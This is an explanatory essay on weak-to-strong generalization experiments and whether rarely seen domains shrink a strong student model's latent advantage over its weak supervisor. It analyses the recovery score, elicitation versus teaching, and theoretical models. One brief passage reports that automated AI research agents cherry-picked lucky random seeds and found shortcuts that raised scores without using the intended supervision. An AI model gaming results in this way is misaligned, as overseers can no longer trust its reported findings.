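# Does data scarcity remove the strong student's knowledge advantage in weak-to-strong experiments?

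## Weak-to-strong experiments and the proposal to use rarely seen domains

A large language model acquires its abilities in two main stages. In pretraining, a developer trains the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous amount of text. The model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of problem-solving this way, without anyone having to label the text. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the same model further on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as questions paired with correct answers. This stage usually depends on someone who can tell which answers are right.

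That dependence creates a problem for AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. Developers steer chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and training reinforces the kind they rate highly. This works well while the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. In the OpenAI paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) give the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably judge whether such code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Ansh explains in *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* that the problem is general, because supervised learning relies heavily on a labeller who is more capable than the model, and naive supervision becomes less effective the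 further models surpass their labellers.

One response is to strengthen the supervisor, for instance by giving human raters AI assistance. In weak-to-strong research, the supervisor stays weak and researchers try to get better performance from the student. They hope for weak-to-strong generalization, in which the student outperforms the supervisor whose labels it was trained on.

### The three training runs

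A direct test would need a model that surpasses its human supervisors and an answer key that those humans could not have written. Burns and colleagues instead used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system, on tasks for which they already had the correct answers. Their models came from the GPT-4 family, had only been pretrained, and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The tasks were answering 22 sets of language classification questions, solving chess puzzles, and predicting which chatbot response people prefer.

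Each experiment takes three training runs. The researchers first fine-tune the small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels and have it label examples it did not train on. Its labels are better than guessing but contain errors. They then fine-tune the large model, the strong student, on those flawed labels. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. The score of this last copy is the strong ceiling, which the paper describes as "everything the strong model knows" about the task. The researchers grade all three models against the correct answers.

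The headline number is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (strong ceiling − supervisor's score)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 75%, and the ceiling model 90%. The student has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 15 ÷ 30 = 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one that falls below its supervisor gets a negative score. Because PGR is a ratio, accuracies of 60%, 61% and 62% also give 0.5. With a gap that small, though, a little measurement error could produce almost any value.

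Researchers still use PGR. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set teams of AI agents to work on raising it. They picked a weak model (Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat) and a strong model (Qwen3-4B-Base) with a substantial performance gap between them, and checked that the weak one did better than chance. They also made sure that a model could not solve the datasets simply by memorising pretraining data. A good weak-to-strong experiment therefore seems to need both a real performance gap and a task without memorised answers. Much of the trouble with rare domains is that these two requirements may conflict.

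### Elicitation, teaching and the latent advantage

Fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels rewards the student for reproducing them, mistakes included. A student that did so perfectly would score exactly as its supervisor does, giving a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues nevertheless expected students to outscore their supervisors, which happened in nearly all their settings. They reasoned that a strong pretrained model should already have good internal representations of the tasks that matter. For example, a model that can write complicated code should intuitively also be able to tell whether the code does what the user asked. On this view, the labels need only indicate which of the student's existing abilities the task calls for.

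This is the difference between eliciting what a model already learned in pretraining and teaching it something new. The OpenAI team was counting on elicitation. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post about the same work, describes the goal as eliciting the strong model's capabilities as if its developers could train it on correct labels.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task designed to defeat the paper's own method, which draws labels out of a model without outside supervision. The researchers assembled pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and always labeled that poem the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. The model could not have learned this preference in pretraining, so the method had nothing to elicit, and it did no better than random guessing with a 70-billion-parameter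 Llama model. The model would presumably have learned the rule quickly from correct labels, since the word "sun" is easy to spot.

The poems also show that the strong ceiling is ambiguous. Fine-tuning on correct labels can elicit knowledge the student already has and teach it new knowledge at the same time, so a high ceiling does not prove that the student had the relevant knowledge beforehand. The experiment is about the student's latent advantage, meaning what its pretraining lets it do on the task beyond the supervisor, whether or not this shows before fine-tuning. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is the usual estimate of that advantage, and it is probably a fair one on familiar tasks.

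*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the effect depends on pretraining. The researchers took 154 snapshots of one 6.9-billion-parameter model, saved at successive points in its pretraining, and trained each as a student on a smaller supervisor model's labels for judging chatbot responses. Students built from roughly the first 15 snapshots essentially failed to outperform the supervisor, while later ones succeeded. But early snapshots are immature in every respect, so the experiment does not show what happens when a mature model lacks knowledge of only one subject.

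### Pretraining leakage

If the advantage comes from pretraining, it matters what was in the pretraining data. Burns and colleagues list "pretraining leakage" among the ways their experiment differs from the real problem, meaning that the pretraining data contains human-level answers to tasks the experiment treats as beyond the supervisor. Their example is SciQ, a set of simple science questions. Similar questions very probably appear in the text OpenAI used to train the GPT-4 family, perhaps on a web forum or in slightly different wording. The small model represents a supervisor who cannot answer these questions reliably, but the large model may have been trained on people's correct answers to them.

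A superhuman system would not have this help on the questions that matter most. No human has written down answers beyond human ability, so the system would have to learn them another way, such as through reinforcement learning, and they might be harder to elicit. A student that recovers half the gap on SciQ may therefore be doing something easier than a superhuman student would have to do. The authors concede that this could make their results too optimistic. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) similarly warns that validating elicitation methods only on standard benchmarks will give overoptimistic results if real uses are harder in ways those benchmarks miss.

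The paper contains a hint that the worry is more than theoretical. When the OpenAI team put five correctly answered examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, the largest models came close to their fine-tuned scores on many of the language tasks. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI superalignment weak to strong generalization* took this as a sign that leakage was "doing a lot of the work". That may be right, but the result shows only that the knowledge was easy to reach. This could be because the answers had leaked, or because the questions were fairly easy for a capable model, even one that had never seen them. Accuracy also dropped when the five examples carried the weak supervisor's answers instead of correct ones, so the labels still mattered.

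Burns and colleagues offered one proof of concept from computer vision, in which a student that had seen no classification labels in pretraining still clearly outperformed its supervisor. They left the question open for language and asked for future work to study and mitigate leakage more systematically. *Weak to strong generalization*, OpenAI's announcement of the paper, also lists fixing the remaining disanalogies as a direction for future research.

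### Rare domains as a remedy

The paper's discussion of leakage and its list of future work don't mention rare subjects, but the idea of testing on them follows directly from the concern about leakage. If the problem is that the student has read the answers, researchers can test it on a subject people have seldom written about, such as a language with few speakers online, an obscure programming language, or the details of a minor historical record. Such a subject is a data-scarce domain, one that appears rarely in ordinary pretraining data even though no one has filtered it out.

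Rare domains are attractive mostly because they are cheaper to use. Removing leaked answers thoroughly requires filtering them out of the pretraining data and training a large model again from scratch, which few research groups can afford. With a rare domain, researchers can keep the same models and change only the test. The three runs stay the same, and groups outside the large companies can carry them out with public models, as EleutherAI's *Weak to strong* did with a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters and a Llama model of 8 billion. Correct answers also still exist because a few people know the language or the records, so researchers can measure a ceiling.

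The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) observes that someone who gives a large language model a new task can never be sure that the model did not see it in training. A rare domain is therefore at best a partial holdout, since it is mostly absent from the pretraining data but researchers can't prove that it is entirely absent. A few documents may be enough to leak a test, particularly if the researchers drew their questions from them.

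A more serious difficulty is that the pretraining text that leaked the answers also gave the student its advantage over its supervisor. A domain scarce enough to keep out the answers may also keep out the background knowledge, leaving two models of very different sizes about equally ignorant. This would defeat the purpose of the experiment, which is to simulate humans supervising a system that surpasses them. Ansh's post notes that research on generalization is most interesting when the capability gap is large.

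*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) states that a weak-to-strong task is non-trivial only if neither the weak labels alone nor the source data alone (for a language model, roughly its pretraining data) are enough to learn it. Leakage can violate the requirement on source data, because a student that was pretrained on the answers hardly needs the labels. Data scarcity reduces this risk, but if the data are too scarce, the source data contribute nothing and the student can learn only from the supervisor's flawed labels.

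Low-resource languages, those with little digital text, show how closely the benefit and the drawback of rarely seen domains can be linked. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) uses seven such languages, among them Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, as natural domains in which two public models of 7 and 8 billion parameters have had very little pretraining exposure and perform extremely poorly without fine-tuning. It compared ways of fine-tuning on good data, with no weak supervisor. In all seven languages, the standard training objective substantially beat an alternative that relies more on what the model already finds probable. One would expect this where pretraining has taught the model little that is useful, and it suggests that fine-tuning in such languages is closer to teaching than to elicitation. The result does not establish how a large model compares with a small one, because both models were of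 similar size. A model can be very weak in Zulu and still be much better at it than a smaller model.

So the effect of scarcity on the latent advantage is an empirical matter, and the evidence has to separate three possibilities.

Data scarcity may shrink the strong student's knowledge advantage. On yes-or-no questions about an obscure body of records, the supervisor might score 52% and the ceiling model 54%, both close to guessing. With only two points to recover, a low PGR would be poor evidence of whether weak supervision works.

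Data scarcity may instead leave the student's advantage intact, or even widen it. A larger model might need fewer encounters with a fact to learn it, in which case the student would still know something about a moderately rare subject when the supervisor did not. The student's advantage might also come more from general skill than from knowledge of the domain. *Quantifying the gain in weak-to-strong generalization* attributes the main difference between weak and strong models to the quality of their internal representations of data. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses a student that brings difficult skills useful across many domains, while the teacher supplies the specialised ability. If real models work this way, a student could know almost nothing about a subject beforehand and still learn more from the supervisor's labels than the supervisor learned from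 the correct ones.

Alternatively, the strong student's advantage may survive but not show up on ordinary tests. A large model and a small one could both fail a simple quiz on a rare subject even if the large one has stored a good deal of knowledge that the quiz doesn't elicit. This can happen even with more familiar material. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, pretrained models could predict the gender of a blog's author far better than people can, yet neither prompting with weak human labels nor commercial post-training brought out the full ability. A researcher who checked for a gap only by quizzing the two models before fine-tuning would then wrongly conclude that the large model lacked the knowledge, and discard a usable domain.

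## What the recovery score means when student and supervisor know equally little

When the ceiling is only slightly above the supervisor's score, as it may be in a data-scarce domain, chance error in the test scores can make PGR unreliable. A wide gap can also mislead, because the student may have learned most of what it knows from the correct labels used to measure the ceiling.

### Dividing by a small gap

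The questions in a test are a sample of those someone could have asked, and another sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n) for a model that answers a share p of n independent questions correctly. With 1,000 questions, it is about 1.5 percentage points for a score of 60% and 0.9 points for 90%.

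Write W, S and C for the scores of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model, and R for PGR, so that R = (S − W)/(C − W). The delta method, a standard approximation for the error of a formula like this, starts from how far R moves when each score moves a little. A small rise in S raises R by 1/(C − W) times the rise. A small rise in C lowers R by R/(C − W) times the rise, and a small rise in W lowers it by (1 − R)/(C − W) times the rise. If the three errors are independent, the squares of their contributions add up:

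SE(R) ≈ √[SE(S)² + R² × SE(C)² + (1 − R)² × SE(W)²] ÷ (C − W)

For scores of 60, 75 and 90% on 1,000 questions, the square root is 1.64 points. Dividing by the 30-point gap gives a standard error of about 0.055, so the PGR of 0.5 is fairly precise. For scores of 60, 61 and 62%, the square root is only slightly larger, at 1.89 points, but the gap is just 2 points, so the standard error is about 0.94. PGR is again 0.5, but the usual margin of two standard errors now runs from about −1.4 to 2.4.

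Even the 0.94 is only a rough estimate, because the delta method is accurate only when the gap is much larger than its standard error, and here the gap is 2 points with a standard error of 2.2. On a fresh set of 1,000 questions, the ceiling model would score below the supervisor nearly one time in five, which would make the denominator negative.

The error falls only with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing it from 0.94 to 0.055 would take about 300,000 questions. A subject that people have seldom written about is unlikely to yield that many. The questions it does yield will probably come from a handful of documents, so they will not be independent. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large.

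Testing all three models on the same questions helps more. The calculation so far assumes that each model answered different questions, but researchers normally give all three the same ones. An unusually hard set then lowers all three scores, and much of the error cancels. If the scores are close together and every pair of models has the same correlation ρ between their right and wrong answers, Miller's formula for paired differences implies that the standard error of PGR is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). In the narrow example, a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 0.94 to 0.67, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 0.30. (Miller's worked example says a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by one third, but the formula gives one half.) Even in the best possible case, where each better model gets right everything the worse one did, the standard error would be about 0.11.

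Real models' predictions, however, vary with the examples used to train them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) ran weak-to-strong training on public models and found that fine-tuning a model on a different random half of the same correct labels flipped about 10% of its predictions. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions, that is 100 changed answers. If each change is as likely to help as to hurt, the score will typically move by about one point, which is the student's entire gain in the narrow example. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) averaged repeated answers rather than repeated training runs, which cut the standard error of a paired comparison on a 164-problem coding test from about 4 points to 1 or 2.

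Luck also affects PGR more when the gap is small. Wen and colleagues found that their AI agents tried many random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that set a training run's random choices, and kept the run that scored best. A lucky seed that raises the student's score by one point adds about 0.03 to PGR when the gap is 30 points, and 0.5 when it is 2.

Even without noise, a small gap between the supervisor and the ceiling can make a small gain look impressive. In the image experiment by Burns and colleagues, the supervisor scored 56.6%. A student built on a weaker model reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 58%. A student built on a stronger model gained nearly twice as many points, reaching 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, but its PGR was only 41.5%. Comparing PGR between a familiar domain and a rare one is therefore not very informative without the raw scores.

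### What goes into the ceiling

Suppose researchers do find a rare domain with a wide gap. The ceiling model may still owe its score more to the correct labels than to its pretraining. Let K be the score the student would reach if someone brought out everything it knew from pretraining and taught it nothing new, and let T be whatever the correct labels add on top. Then C = K + T, and the denominator of PGR splits in two:

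C − W = (K − W) + T

The part in brackets is the latent advantage. It probably makes up most of the gap on a familiar task. In a data-scarce domain, however, K may be close to chance, and T can account for nearly all of the gap.

Researchers measure C and W, but they can't infer K from either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that an improvement after fine-tuning does not by itself show whether the training created a new capability, whichever training method was used. The student's score before training doesn't show this either. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a hidden capability and an absent one can start from the same score and both improve with more data.

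Elicitation and teaching differ in how much information the model has to absorb. Donoway and colleagues measure this in bits. They add up the model's prediction error on each training label just before it trains on that label, then subtract the error the finished model would make on the same number of new examples. The remainder, called excess description length, is the useful information that training put into the model. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to real models, reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to elicit a large fraction of what the model could do. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from fine-tuning.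 That few parameters can't hold much new knowledge, so where this happens, K must account for a large share of the ceiling.

How large T can get in a rare domain depends on what there is to learn. Two of the simplified models in Donoway and colleagues' paper show the extremes. In one, the learner chooses between several possible rules, and a single well-chosen example can identify the right one. In the other, the learner must see an example of each of many separate items. If the examples arrive at random, the learner needs roughly n × ln n examples on average to cover n items, or about 7,500 for 1,000 items.

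An obscure programming language is closer to the first kind, since a modest number of correct labels may teach a rule that applies to every test question. The details of a minor historical record are closer to the second, since the labels help only with the facts they cover. Suppose the student knows none of the facts in a two-choice test and starts out guessing. If the correct labels cover 60% of those facts, the ceiling model will get those right and half of the rest, for a score of 80%. The ceiling would look fairly high even though the student had no prior knowledge. If the labels cover none of the tested facts, T will be close to zero, and a high ceiling would be much better evidence of prior knowledge.

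The ceiling can also be too low. Correct labels are likely to be scarce in a rare domain, and fine-tuning on only a few may not bring out everything the student knows. T is then negative, and the gap understates the student's latent advantage.

### When the supervisor knows more than the student

The bracket K − W can be negative, because the supervisor has trained on correct labels and the student has not. This matters little on a science quiz, since a large model has trained on plenty of scientific text. In a rare domain, those correct labels may be most of what either model ever learns about the subject, in which case the small supervisor knows more about it than the larger, more capable student.

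Something like this happens even on ordinary tasks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* paired four supervisors of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the language tasks from the OpenAI paper. Before weak-to-strong training, with only a small classifier trained on top, the students averaged 75.1%, below the supervisors' 79.2%. Training on the supervisors' labels raised the students to 82.5%. Their ceiling was 86.3%, so these averages give a PGR of about 0.46.

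The researchers then sorted the test questions by which models answered them correctly. Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model right, the trained student was right 71.9% of the time, which they attribute to elicitation. Where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model wrong, the student was still right 42.2% of the time, apparently because it had learned things from the supervisor that pretraining and correct labels had not taught the ceiling model. Where both were wrong, the student was right only about 12% of the time, roughly what random flips between training runs would produce. The 42% probably overstates how much the student learned from the supervisor, since models tend to disagree on borderline questions, where retraining changes the answer more often. Still, it is far above 12%, and the students had ample background knowledge for these tasks. A student with less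 knowledge would presumably rely on the supervisor more.

If so, the "ceiling" need not be an upper limit. The researchers counted a question as answerable if either the supervisor or the ceiling model got it right, and found that 89.2% were, almost three points above the usual ceiling. A student that combined both kinds of knowledge well could have a PGR above 1, so they reported the student's improvement over its own starting point instead.

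A student can also become more accurate than its teacher without any hidden knowledge of the subject, for example by averaging out the teacher's mistakes. If 101 labels all bear on the same yes-or-no rule, and each has an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. A student that learns the rule from the whole set can therefore be far more accurate than any single label. Burns and colleagues showed this effect by taking correct labels for science questions and randomly corrupting them until they were only as accurate as a supervisor's. Students trained on these labels were substantially more accurate than the labels themselves. The gain mostly disappeared when the student could easily reproduce the supervisor's errors. Averaging is therefore most likely to help in a rare domain that has general rules and a supervisor whose mistakes are random.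 It cannot correct an isolated fact whose only label is wrong.

The student may also reason better than the supervisor. It may understand a question that the supervisor does not, or notice that one of two answers is absurd, and so apply the little it has been taught more widely. Or it may find a shortcut. Wen and colleagues' agents found ways to do well on their mathematics and coding tests without using the weak supervision or the strong model's latent capabilities. On the mathematics test, for example, the most common answer to a problem was often correct.

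When teaching accounts for the gain, the supervisor may have been unnecessary, because the correct labels used to train it could have trained the strong model directly. PGR doesn't compare the weakly supervised student with a strong model trained only on those limited correct labels, but *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) defines a second score, the outperforming ratio, that does. A ratio below 1 means that direct training would have been more accurate and used fewer resources.

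### Four students with the same score

The table gives invented scores for four students on a two-choice test of 1,000 questions. The students differ in how much they know beforehand and in how well they learn from labels. In every case, the supervisor scores 60% and PGR is 0.5. Researchers can't directly observe K, the second column. The standard errors assume unpaired tests.

| Student | Prior knowledge fully brought out (K) | Supervisor (W) | Trained student (S) | Ceiling (C) | PGR (standard error) | Correct reading |
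|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows much, learns well | 82% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 0.5 (0.055) | The latent advantage is 22 of the 30 points. The gain is probably mostly elicitation, with some teaching mixed in. |
| Knows much, learns poorly | 79% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 0.5 (0.088) | The latent advantage is 19 of the 20 points. PGR means what its designers intended: weak labels brought out about half of it. |
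| Knows little, learns well | 52% | 60% | 72% | 84% | 0.5 (0.072) | The student starts 8 points behind the supervisor, and correct labels add 32. The gain comes from teaching, averaging or better reasoning. |
| Knows little, learns poorly | 52% | 60% | 61% | 62% | 0.5 (0.94) | There is almost nothing to recover, and the score is noise. |

The two students that learn well have similar scores, with precise PGRs and wide gaps, yet one had a large latent advantage and the other had none. The student that knows little still benefited from being the larger model, because the ability to learn quickly is itself a product of pretraining. But its result is not evidence that a weak supervisor can draw out knowledge the supervisor lacks, which is what the experiment was meant to test.

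PGR can mislead in a different way when the student knows a lot, because it measures progress from the supervisor's score, not from the student's own starting score. If the student that learns poorly could already score its 79% when prompted without fine-tuning, then training on weak labels lowered its score to 70%, yet PGR would still be 0.5. Burns and colleagues saw this kind of drop on chess puzzles. Their models had seen many chess games in pretraining, and some students trained by much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

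A student that knows little and learns poorly is the easiest case to recognise, and researchers tend to exclude such cases. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* left out HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, because both weak and strong models often scored below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Wen and colleagues chose their model pair partly for the substantial gap between the two models. Both decisions are sensible, but they mean that published weak-to-strong results come largely from tasks with a substantial gap, so those results can't show how often a rare domain would leave no gap to recover.

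## Theories of how pretraining lets a student outdo its supervisor

Published experiments mostly leave out tasks with no gap to recover, so they can't show when a rare domain would close the gap. In theoretical work, several groups have replaced the language models with much simpler learners and proved when a student trained on flawed labels becomes more accurate than the supervisor that produced them. The proofs make explicit what the student must already have when this training starts, so one can ask which of those things it would lack if pretraining had hardly covered the subject.

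### Errors the student cannot reproduce

A student that reproduced its supervisor's labels perfectly would do no better than the supervisor, so any gain has to come from labels it fails to reproduce. *Quantifying the gain in weak-to-strong generalization* formalizes this observation in a theorem. The paper treats a pretrained model as a fixed representation, a set of numerical features computed from each input, and a strong model as one with better features. Fine-tuning only chooses how to combine the features into a prediction, usually as a weighted sum.

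The paper measures error as the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the correct values. The misfit is the same quantity taken between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's labels. The main theorem is then

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 5 and the student's best fit to the supervisor's labels still differs from them by 3, the student's error is at most 2.

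The proof treats each prediction rule as a point and defines the squared distance between two points as the average squared difference between their predictions. The rules that the student can form make up a region, and training moves the student to the point in that region closest to the supervisor. If the region is convex (it has no dents) and contains the correct rule, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the correct rule meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the supervisor's squared distance from the correct rule is then at least the student's squared distance from it plus the misfit (the squared distance between student and supervisor).

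The paper's second theorem relaxes the assumption that the correct rule lies inside the student's region, which may fail in a rare domain. If the best possible use of the student's features still leaves an error of ε, the bound on the student's error loosens by an amount proportional to √ε, plus terms that shrink as the number of weak labels grows. Reducing ε a hundredfold therefore reduces the √ε term only tenfold. Once that term exceeds the misfit, the theorem no longer guarantees any gain. The paper suggests that a strong model could reach a small ε by seeing abundant pretraining data, so data scarcity may leave ε larger.

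The same paper also warns against equating size with strength. When samples were scarce, its less expressive model produced the better representation, and the paper argues that this model should count as the strong one in that case.

### The part of the task that the student cannot represent

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) replaces the inequality with an exact formula. The student projects the supervisor's labels onto a fixed representation, which keeps the part of the labels that a weighted sum of the representation's features can produce and drops the rest.

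The supervisor's error splits the same way. The student inherits the part of the error that its features can express and filters out the remainder. Unfortunately, it also drops any part of the correct answer that its features cannot express. Write A for the average squared size of that lost part. Then

student's error = inherited error + A

gain = filtered error − A

A is also the error of the ceiling model, because a student trained on correct labels would lose the same part of the answer.

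Suppose the supervisor's error is 5, and the student filters out 3 and inherits the other 2. The table shows what happens as A grows. PGR here is based on errors instead of scores, and equals the gain divided by the difference between the supervisor's error and the ceiling model's.

| A (also the ceiling model's error) | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.60 |
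| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | −1 | −1.00 |

In every row, the supervisor's mistakes add exactly 2 to the error the student would have with correct labels. PGR falls from 0.6 to −1 only because the student's features cover less of the task. A researcher who looked only at PGR might conclude that weak labels work badly in this domain, even though they add no more error than they did when PGR was 0.6.

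Li and Cai do not model where the representation comes from, so the claim that missing pretraining should raise A is an inference, though a fairly direct one. A language model forms its features while learning to predict its pretraining text. If that text hardly mentions a subject, little in training pushes the model to form features that distinguish cases within it, and a weighted sum of the features cannot recover a distinction that none of them captures.

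A strong model may still be able to learn a rare subject if it resembles a common one. *Quantifying the gain in weak-to-strong generalization* compares the strong model to a multilingual person learning Italian, who can draw on features of Spanish and French. By the same reasoning, an obscure language with well-documented relatives should raise A less than unrelated facts.

Scarcity also affects the supervisor. The bottom row of the table is possible only if the supervisor has some information about the part of the task that the student cannot represent. Without any, its error on that part would be at least 4, whereas the filtered error is only 3. Negative gains therefore require a supervisor that is ahead of the student somewhere, which could happen in a rare domain if the supervisor had learned something from fine-tuning on correct labels that the student's frozen features cannot express.

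Shared ignorance can raise both models' error without reducing the student's gain. If we add a part worth 4 units of error to the task in the first row of the table, and neither model has any information about that part, the supervisor's error becomes 9, the student's 6 and the ceiling model's 4. The gain is still 3 and PGR is still 0.6. The gap closes completely only when the shared ignorance covers the whole task and the supervisor makes no other errors for the student to filter out. So a domain in which both models do poorly can still be useful if the student has an advantage on some part of the task.

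A positive A also makes the misfit unreliable as a sign of improvement. This matters because researchers can measure misfit without knowing any correct answers. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same supervisor labels, the same trained student and the same misfit of 1. The student ends up 1 unit worse than its supervisor in the first situation, where the part of the labels it could not reproduce was correct, and 3 units better in the second, where that part was wrong.

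Only correct labels can distinguish the two situations. The number of labels needed to confirm a gain grows with the inverse square of its size, so a gain half as large takes about four times as many. Li and Cai add that correct labels collected at random may never cover the rare parts of a task.

The formula holds for squared error, not for the percentage of questions answered correctly, and the paper tests it only on synthetic data. It also assumes that fine-tuning does not change the features. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* points out that Burns and colleagues got substantially larger gains when fine-tuning also updated the features. If the features change, A could fall during training, and the student's success would depend on whether training finds the features the student needs.

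### Pretraining as a starting direction

Yao and colleagues study a student that can represent the task completely, so A is zero, but may never find the right answer. Each input is a list of d numbers, and the correct output depends on a particular weighted sum of them, passed through a fixed nonlinear function. Learning the task means finding the right weights, which form a direction in d-dimensional space. The supervisor's direction is correlated with the correct one but somewhat off.

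Pretraining applies principal component analysis to unlabeled inputs to find the direction along which they vary most. Fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels then starts from that direction. The alignment coefficient ρ measures how closely this direction matches the correct one, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they coincide.

Success depends on the student starting inside an "effective region" around the correct direction. There, training pulls the student towards the truth with a strength of at least μ times its distance from the truth, while the supervisor's bias pushes it off course with a strength of at most φ. The pull towards the truth is therefore stronger until the student is within roughly φ/μ of it. The student improves at first, then levels off at a distance set by the supervisor's bias and the noise of training on individual examples. The theorem bounds only the student's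 distance from the truth. The student surpasses the supervisor only if the supervisor is further away, a separate condition that is plausible for a weak model.

A student that starts in a random direction fails to learn the task. Its correlation with the correct direction is typically about 1/√d, or 0.01 when the dimension d is 10,000. Yao and colleagues consider only tasks without a simple linear or quadratic trend, so there is very little signal near such a start. When the number of examples is proportional to d, noise obscures that signal, and the student learns almost nothing even from correct labels. The ceiling model would then score below the supervisor, making the denominator of PGR negative.

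For the three nonlinear functions the paper works out, the proof guarantees an effective region that extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the truth. In simulations the region extended to about 50 degrees. Students that started with a correlation of 0.1 never surpassed the supervisor, while those that started at 0.7 or above soon did. If training went on too long, the student's error rose back towards the supervisor's.

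In this model, pretraining can fail to help with a rare subject in two ways. The pretraining data may have a strong pattern that is irrelevant to the subject, which makes ρ low. Or the relevant pattern may be too faint, or supported by too few samples, for pretraining to detect. The harder the pattern is to detect, the higher ρ must be, and beyond some point no value of ρ is high enough.

Either way, the model has a threshold, so the student might lose almost none of its gain on a moderately rare subject and all of it on a slightly rarer one. The checkpoint experiment by Yao and colleagues is consistent with a threshold for pretraining as a whole.

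*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* includes a linear model in which the advantage fades more gradually. In this model, pretraining makes the student favour one direction, which reduces error in proportion to the square of that direction's correlation with the correct one, so halving the correlation leaves a quarter of the benefit. A student whose pretrained direction fits the task poorly never outperforms a well-tuned supervisor.

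Both theoretical models represent pretraining as a single direction. A real language model learns a very large number of features, and even if it has barely encountered a subject, it still starts with everything it learned elsewhere. The random start is therefore an extreme case, and probably a poor description of a mature language model facing one unfamiliar subject.

### General skills and specialised labels

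*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also deals with this more realistic case, using the example of holding a coherent conversation in an unfamiliar language. This takes logical reasoning, which is hard to learn but useful in many domains, and vocabulary and grammar, which are conceptually simple but specific to the language.

The paper represents the two skills as hidden directions, and the correct output is the sum of an easy function of one and a hard function of the other. The supervisor and student are both small neural networks. The supervisor starts from random weights and, in one training step on correct labels, learns the easy, specialised direction but not the hard one. The student's weights already contain the hard direction, which represents a skill learned from pretraining on other tasks. In one training step on the supervisor's labels, the student learns the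 specialised direction and retains the hard one.

On this account, a strong student may keep some advantage in a rare domain if the task calls for a general skill. For example, finding a bug in a program written in an obscure language takes reasoning as well as knowledge of the syntax, so the student could benefit from weak labels that teach it the syntax. But recalling a date from a minor historical record takes little besides knowing the date, so a student that never learned it can only copy the supervisor's answer.

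The argument also relies on the specialised skill being the easy one. If the unfamiliar part of the domain were hard to learn, this supervisor would not learn it from correct labels and could not teach it to the student. The proof covers only a single training step. It shows that the student's weights align with both directions, but not that the student's error is lower than the supervisor's. The paper also notes that too much training on the supervisor's labels could make the student forget the hard skill.

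Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, extend the analysis to many training steps and assume less prior knowledge. Pretraining has narrowed their student's search to a smaller space of s dimensions within the d-dimensional input space, but has not given it the exact direction for a task. The number of training examples the student needs grows as s to the power 1.5, apart from logarithmic factors, and does not depend on d.

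This suggests a third way scarcity might act. If thinner pretraining left the student with a search space ten times as large, the student would need about 32 times as many weak labels. It would still have its advantage, but a rare domain may not offer enough material for that many labels.

The theorem requires the supervisor to be very accurate on the specialised task already, and it does not guarantee that the student will get closer to the correct direction than the supervisor is. The student outperforms the supervisor because of its other skills, which training on the weak labels preserves. The student also generates its own training inputs, and nearly all of them must fall within the right s-dimensional space. Awano and Suzuki justify this condition by assuming that the student learned about the task in pretraining, which is doubtful for a subject it has rarely seen.

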